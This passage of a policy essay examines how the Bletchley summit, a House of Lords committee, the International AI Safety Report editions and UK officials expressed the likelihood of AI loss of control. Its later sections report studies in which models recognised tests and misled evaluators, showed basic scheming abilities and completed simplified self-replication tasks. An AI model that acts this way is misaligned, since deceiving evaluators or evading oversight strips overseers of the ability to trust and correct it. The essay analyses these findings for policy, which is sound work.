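The roundtable's summary then lists measures that might be suitable in the near term, including greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development and "potentially even a pause". In Annex A, the same finding had led to a discussion of safety tests and reporting rules. An argument that a risk has not been ruled out can support either response. The participants saw a practical obstacle to a pause, since it would depend on governments stopping "bad actors" from evading it. In May, Blumenthal and Booker had dismissed a pause for much the same reason.

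Another proposal would have reduced the need for an official estimate. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) includes a suggestion that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Russell had urged in the Senate. Regulators would still need some numbers, because they would have to decide how much proof was enough, and participants also discussed limiting how often a system could fail. Participants left these ideas for later summits. For the time being, several governments and companies agreed on safety tests for the next generation of models before release, and the countries present backed a scientific report led by Bengio.

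Critics thought the organisers had put the emphasis in the wrong place. Bender and Hanna had argued this before the summit, and participants in a roundtable chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford made a similar case there. In their summary, they described the societal risks of existing AI as "an existential threat to democracy", human rights and equality. They used "existential" for harms to institutions and rights, which people can take seriously without a forecast of superhuman AI.

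The Chair's Summary replied that work on frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms, and that the two should go ahead together. That is true, but the critics were objecting to how ministers divided their limited time and money between the two, and the organisers would have had to defend that division to answer them.

### The Lords committee sets dates

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also objected in *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024 after an inquiry with 41 expert witnesses. The committee supported the government's general approach but thought it had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It called concerns about existential risk, which it defined as a global threat to human life, "exaggerated".

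The committee judged existential risk for set periods, which the October papers did not do. It used phrases that also appear on the yardstick, so its judgments can be converted into percentages.

| The committee's judgment | Chance of the event on the yardstick |
|---|---|
| "Remote chance", with no period given | 0–5% |
| "Almost certain" not to happen within three years | 0–5% |
| "Highly likely" not to happen within a decade | 10–20% |

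These estimates are inconsistent. If the chance of a global catastrophe ever happening is at most 5%, the chance of one within a decade can't be 10% or more. To be consistent with the yardstick, the committee should have called it "almost certain" that no catastrophe would happen within the decade. It probably meant only that it was less sure about ten years than about three. But a reader who applied the official percentages would conclude that the committee, which was trying to reassure people, had put the risk of a global catastrophe by 2034 at 10% or higher.

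The committee weighed testimony to reach its judgment. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Russell thought that such models were only "a piece of the puzzle" and could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. The committee also noted surveys estimating a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035.

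One of those surveys, by AI Impacts, could have been used for a rough estimate. Multiplying a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives by the median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does gives 0.5%. That would be too high if the bad outcome came long after the technology, and too low if less capable AI could also cause one. It is still more informative than "highly likely not", and it supports the committee's view that the near-term risk was small.

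The committee defined a catastrophe short of extinction as around 1,000 deaths in the UK or more than £10 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the forecasting tournament had used. It judged such catastrophes "not likely within three years" but said that they could not be ruled out. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had confirmed that there were no agreed warning signs for such an event, so the committee asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of how one might come about. It also called for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models, because it thought relying on a few companies' voluntary commitments would be "naïve".

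The committee took the extreme risks less seriously than Sunak had, but asked for stricter rules. The number of deaths used as the threshold helps explain this. A disaster that kills about a thousand people or more must be at least as likely as one that kills a tenth of humanity, because the first category includes the second and many smaller disasters. Someone who sees almost no chance of extinction can still want compulsory tests to prevent an AI-assisted chemical attack.

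The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2024), replied on 17 April that the government agreed about the scale of the change and also compared it to the invention of the internet. Baroness Stowell (2024), who chaired the committee, wrote back on 2 May that she was pleased the government accepted its assessment of "the stakes, trends and overarching approach". According to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, her complaints were about market competition, on which she wanted more action, and copyright, where she called the government's work "inadequate and deteriorating".

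## The International AI Safety Report and government responses, 2024 to 2026

The scientific report that countries agreed to support at Bletchley has had three editions: an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second full report in February 2026. Two shorter "key updates" came out in October and November 2025. Yoshua Bengio has chaired the whole series. Sunak modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments and ties its likelihood terms to percentages. The AI safety reports give no percentage for loss of control. They describe the disagreement among experts in words, and the wording has changed from one edition to the next.

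### Who writes the report

The UK government commissioned the report and provides its secretariat through the AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. Companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and a panel of government nominees then received a fuller draft. The writers decided which comments to accept.

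The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the nominees' role as giving technical feedback only. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. The UK government said on its web page for the 2025 report that neither industry nor governments had influenced the content.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition, states that it took no input from the private sector, to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the reviewers of both later editions. Thirty countries nominated panel members for the January 2025 edition, including the United States, which chose a Commerce Department official. The other 29 countries nominated members for the 2026 edition, but the United States did not.

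Contributors to the 2026 edition disagree about AI risk and how to estimate it. Its senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, who have both warned of catastrophe, and Narayanan, who has argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Its writers include Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the forecasting tournament's AI results, and Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author.

Panel members could have their disagreements noted at the back of the interim edition, and only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on AI's effects on education and democracy, and called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission. He did not dispute the passage on how likely loss of control was. The later editions have no page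 of differing views, but this is weak evidence that the panel agreed, since members have little reason to object to a report that lists every opinion.

### From three groups of experts to two

None of the three editions gives a probability of loss of control or reports a survey result about it in its section on the subject.

| Edition | Expert opinion on loss of control | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
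| May 2024 | Implausible; likely; or "low-likelihood" but severe | Mathematical models and early experiments |
| January 2025 | Implausible; likely; or "modest-likelihood" but severe | Early signs of the abilities needed to evade oversight |
| October 2025 (update) | No likelihood in its highlights | Models that recognise tests and mislead evaluators |
| February 2026 | Implausible; or "sufficiently likely" to merit attention | Better planning, and more frequent recognition of tests |

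The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* explained why it went no further. It said that researchers had no agreed method for assessing the likelihood, and that expert opinion could offer some guidance but "cannot replace research". On the report's government web page, UK officials summarized the three groups by saying only that experts have different views.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) kept the three groups and added a period, "the next several years". Some experts considered loss of control implausible in that time, some considered it likely, and others saw it as a "modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high severity". The report did not name anyone in these groups or estimate their sizes. It also did not define "modest", so readers can't tell whether the change from "low" meant that experts had become more worried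 or was only a change in wording.

The groups are also hard to compare with the surveys, because losing control of an AI system would not necessarily be a catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report pointed out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. An expert could think it likely that some AI system will escape control but very unlikely that many people will die as a result.

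The 2025 edition is more useful on why experts disagree. Loss of control would require AI systems that could undermine human control and that used this ability, either because someone told them to or because training had given them the wrong goals. The 2025 edition concluded that nobody could rule out sufficient capabilities within several years if AI progress was extremely rapid, but that they were unlikely in that time if progress was slower. Experts therefore disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress, which is easier to study.

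The evidence on whether AI systems would use the ability was mixed. Some mathematical models suggest that most wrong goals would lead a capable system to resist its overseers, because they might interfere with the goal. But the best-known of these models falsely assume that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training. There was some direct evidence about the ability itself. OpenAI had commissioned outside tests of its o1 model, and the testers found that it had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", which means pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. The International AI Safety Report called the overall advance since the interim edition "modest".

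*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an October update to the January edition, reported a problem with testing models. In a small number of studies, models recognised that they were being evaluated and misled the evaluators about their abilities or training objectives. Most of this evidence came from laboratories, and it was uncertain what it meant for ordinary use. The November update covered safeguards and risk management.

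Such behaviour makes good test results less reassuring. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a safe model always passes the test. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. If the dangerous model can recognise the test and so passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models now regularly recognized when they were being tested. They still judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, in particular the ability to work on their own for long periods, although the length of task that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They added a third condition for loss of control, that people would have to deploy the system somewhere it could do harm, such as in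 an energy grid or with access to cloud computing.

The same edition describes two groups of experts instead of three. Some find loss of control implausible, while others find it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because it could be so severe. The second group could include people with very different estimates. The description is vaguer than in 2025, even though more evidence was available. The referencing is better, with six works by people who think human extinction plausible and four by people who do not. The edition also includes the doubters' arguments that AI may never develop the necessary abilities and that monitoring may catch dangerous behaviour first.

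### The evidence dilemma

The report's main contribution to the argument about precaution is what Bengio calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

Choosing between acting now and waiting requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, although the dilemma itself only requires that both mistakes be possible. The policy in the earlier example removes a tenth of the risk and costs 1% of the potential loss, L. A government that waits spends nothing if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but if the danger is real, it benefits only if proof arrives in time. Let p be the probability of catastrophe and t the chance of timely proof if the danger is real. On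 average, acting now gains 0.1pL − 0.01L, and waiting gains pt(0.1L − 0.01L). Acting now is therefore better when p is above 0.01 ÷ (0.1 − 0.09t).

If proof would never arrive in time, the threshold is 10%, as before. If timely proof has an even chance, the threshold rises to about 18%, and if it has a 90% chance, to about 53%. So the government needs to estimate both the probability of catastrophe and the probability of timely proof, and experts disagree about both. People who expect sudden leaps in AI capability should want to act at a lower probability of catastrophe than people who expect gradual progress with plenty of warning.

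Google DeepMind's researchers make a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They accept that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but they reject waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. They would address some other risks later, partly because they expect capabilities to grow without large jumps.

A government can partly avoid the dilemma by adopting policies that produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that regulation should first help people identify and study the risks, and lists 15 ways to do it. It warns that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can lead governments to neglect some risks, and notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such demands to delay action. *The California Report on Frontier AI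 Policy* (2025) quotes Bengio's dilemma and also recommends policies that produce evidence faster. This approach works even if a catastrophe is unlikely, because gathering evidence costs little compared with the damage a catastrophe would do, but a government still has to judge when it has enough evidence.

Some companies and governments have set rules in advance that require safeguards once a model shows a particular ability, but someone still has to choose which ability. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues said it was an open problem to determine when a model would be "sufficiently likely to undermine control to warrant mandatory mitigation". That is a probability threshold, and nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model has crossed it.

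The interim report went slightly further than the dilemma. Its conclusion argued that the "precautionary principle" implied an urgent need to build consensus and to spend resources on understanding and addressing the risks. The report had just said that experts disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes were, so this argument rested on those outcomes not having been ruled out. As at Bletchley, the proposed action was mild enough for such an argument to support.

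### The comparison with climate reports

The IPCC uses likelihood words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "unlikely" means at most 33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. It separately rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality and consistency of the evidence, so readers can tell an improbable event from a poorly understood one. The International AI Safety Report has no such scale for loss of control. Its 2025 edition says some experts consider loss of control within several years "likely". That would mean a probability of at least 66% on the IPCC's scale and 55–75% on the UK's probability yardstick, but the report may not use the word in either sense.

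There is a good case that describing the range in words is the honest choice. Climate scientists have long temperature records and models based on physics, the two kinds of support that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing for AI, yet even the IPCC doesn't insist on a number. In its 2010 guidance, the IPCC tells authors dealing with a poorly understood process to describe the evidence and the level of agreement instead, in terms such as "limited evidence, low agreement". Bengio's writers did something close to this. A single percentage would also have hidden the disagreement, and critics could have dismissed the whole report over it.

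The argument against this approach is that policymakers can't weigh a risk if they know only its severity. The interim edition's glossary defines AI risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that governments had started the report so that institutions could act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of the risks. A minister who reads that loss of control is either implausible or likely enough to merit attention can't decide from that whether to spend £10 million or £10 billion on preventing it.

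The International AI Safety Report could have answered much of this objection without endorsing any estimate by printing the medians from the survey of AI researchers and from the forecasting tournament, with a note that the questions differed and a confidence rating of "very low". Readers would then have known what "implausible" and "likely" meant.

The International AI Safety Report does use forecasts on other subjects. The 2026 edition involved work with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, on forecasts of AI capabilities. Events will show within a few years whether a capability forecast was right, but nobody can check a forecast of long-run risk that soon. This is a reason to give the long-run figures less weight, but it doesn't explain leaving them out.

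### How British officials described the disagreement

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that "many experts" took the possibility of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control seriously. It described this outcome as uncertain but severe enough to warrant close attention. In October 2023, officials had cited "many experts" on both sides, but the new report mentioned only the worried ones and again gave no probability.

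The institute published measurements of how well models did on simplified versions of the tasks an AI system would need to complete to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power and passing identity checks. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still weak at the later steps, such as keeping access to the computers they had copied themselves onto, and the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

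It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model that reasoned about this without being prompted, though a few recognized the test and acted differently. These results bear on two of the conditions for loss of control, showing that models' abilities are rising quickly and that there is little sign so far of models using them against their overseers. An official could reasonably become more worried after reading them, but couldn't turn a 60% success rate on simplified tasks into a probability of catastrophe.

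The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing on autonomous AI for a debate on 8 January 2026. It described the likelihood and impact of loss of control as uncertain, and reported that experts disagreed about "when, if ever" AI systems that actively undermine control would become a significant risk. The phrase "if ever" allows for experts who doubt that they will, which the institute's wording did not. The briefing cited the Government Office for Science's October 2023 paper as evidence of the disagreement.

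The debate was a response to a warning in October 2025 by Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm. He was arguing that the risk could not be ruled out, and he used this to justify having the security services think about it. In December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in almost exactly the institute's words that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it warranted close attention.

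The policies in the briefing vary much more than the descriptions of the risk. The government had commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to respond to a loss-of-control emergency. ControlAI, a campaign group backed by more than 100 parliamentarians, wanted a ban on developing superintelligent AI. The government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had not published a bill, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was considering action in specific areas instead of one large law. Supporters of each approach could accept that the risk was uncertain and potentially severe.

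The United Nations now has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work. They dropped bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, where evidence is thinnest. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities.

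### Trump and Burnham in late 2026

On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Some surveyed AI researchers had also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. But "hoax" implies that the people giving warnings are dishonest, not just wrong.

By early November Trump had softened. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. His condition about China limits how far precautions may set the United States back, but how much those precautions are worth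 depends on the size of the risk.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He argued mainly from timing, warning that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Like the dates given by the Senate witnesses, this is a reason to act quickly if the danger is real, but it doesn't show how probable the danger is.

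Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. *Business Quarter* reported in December, in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.
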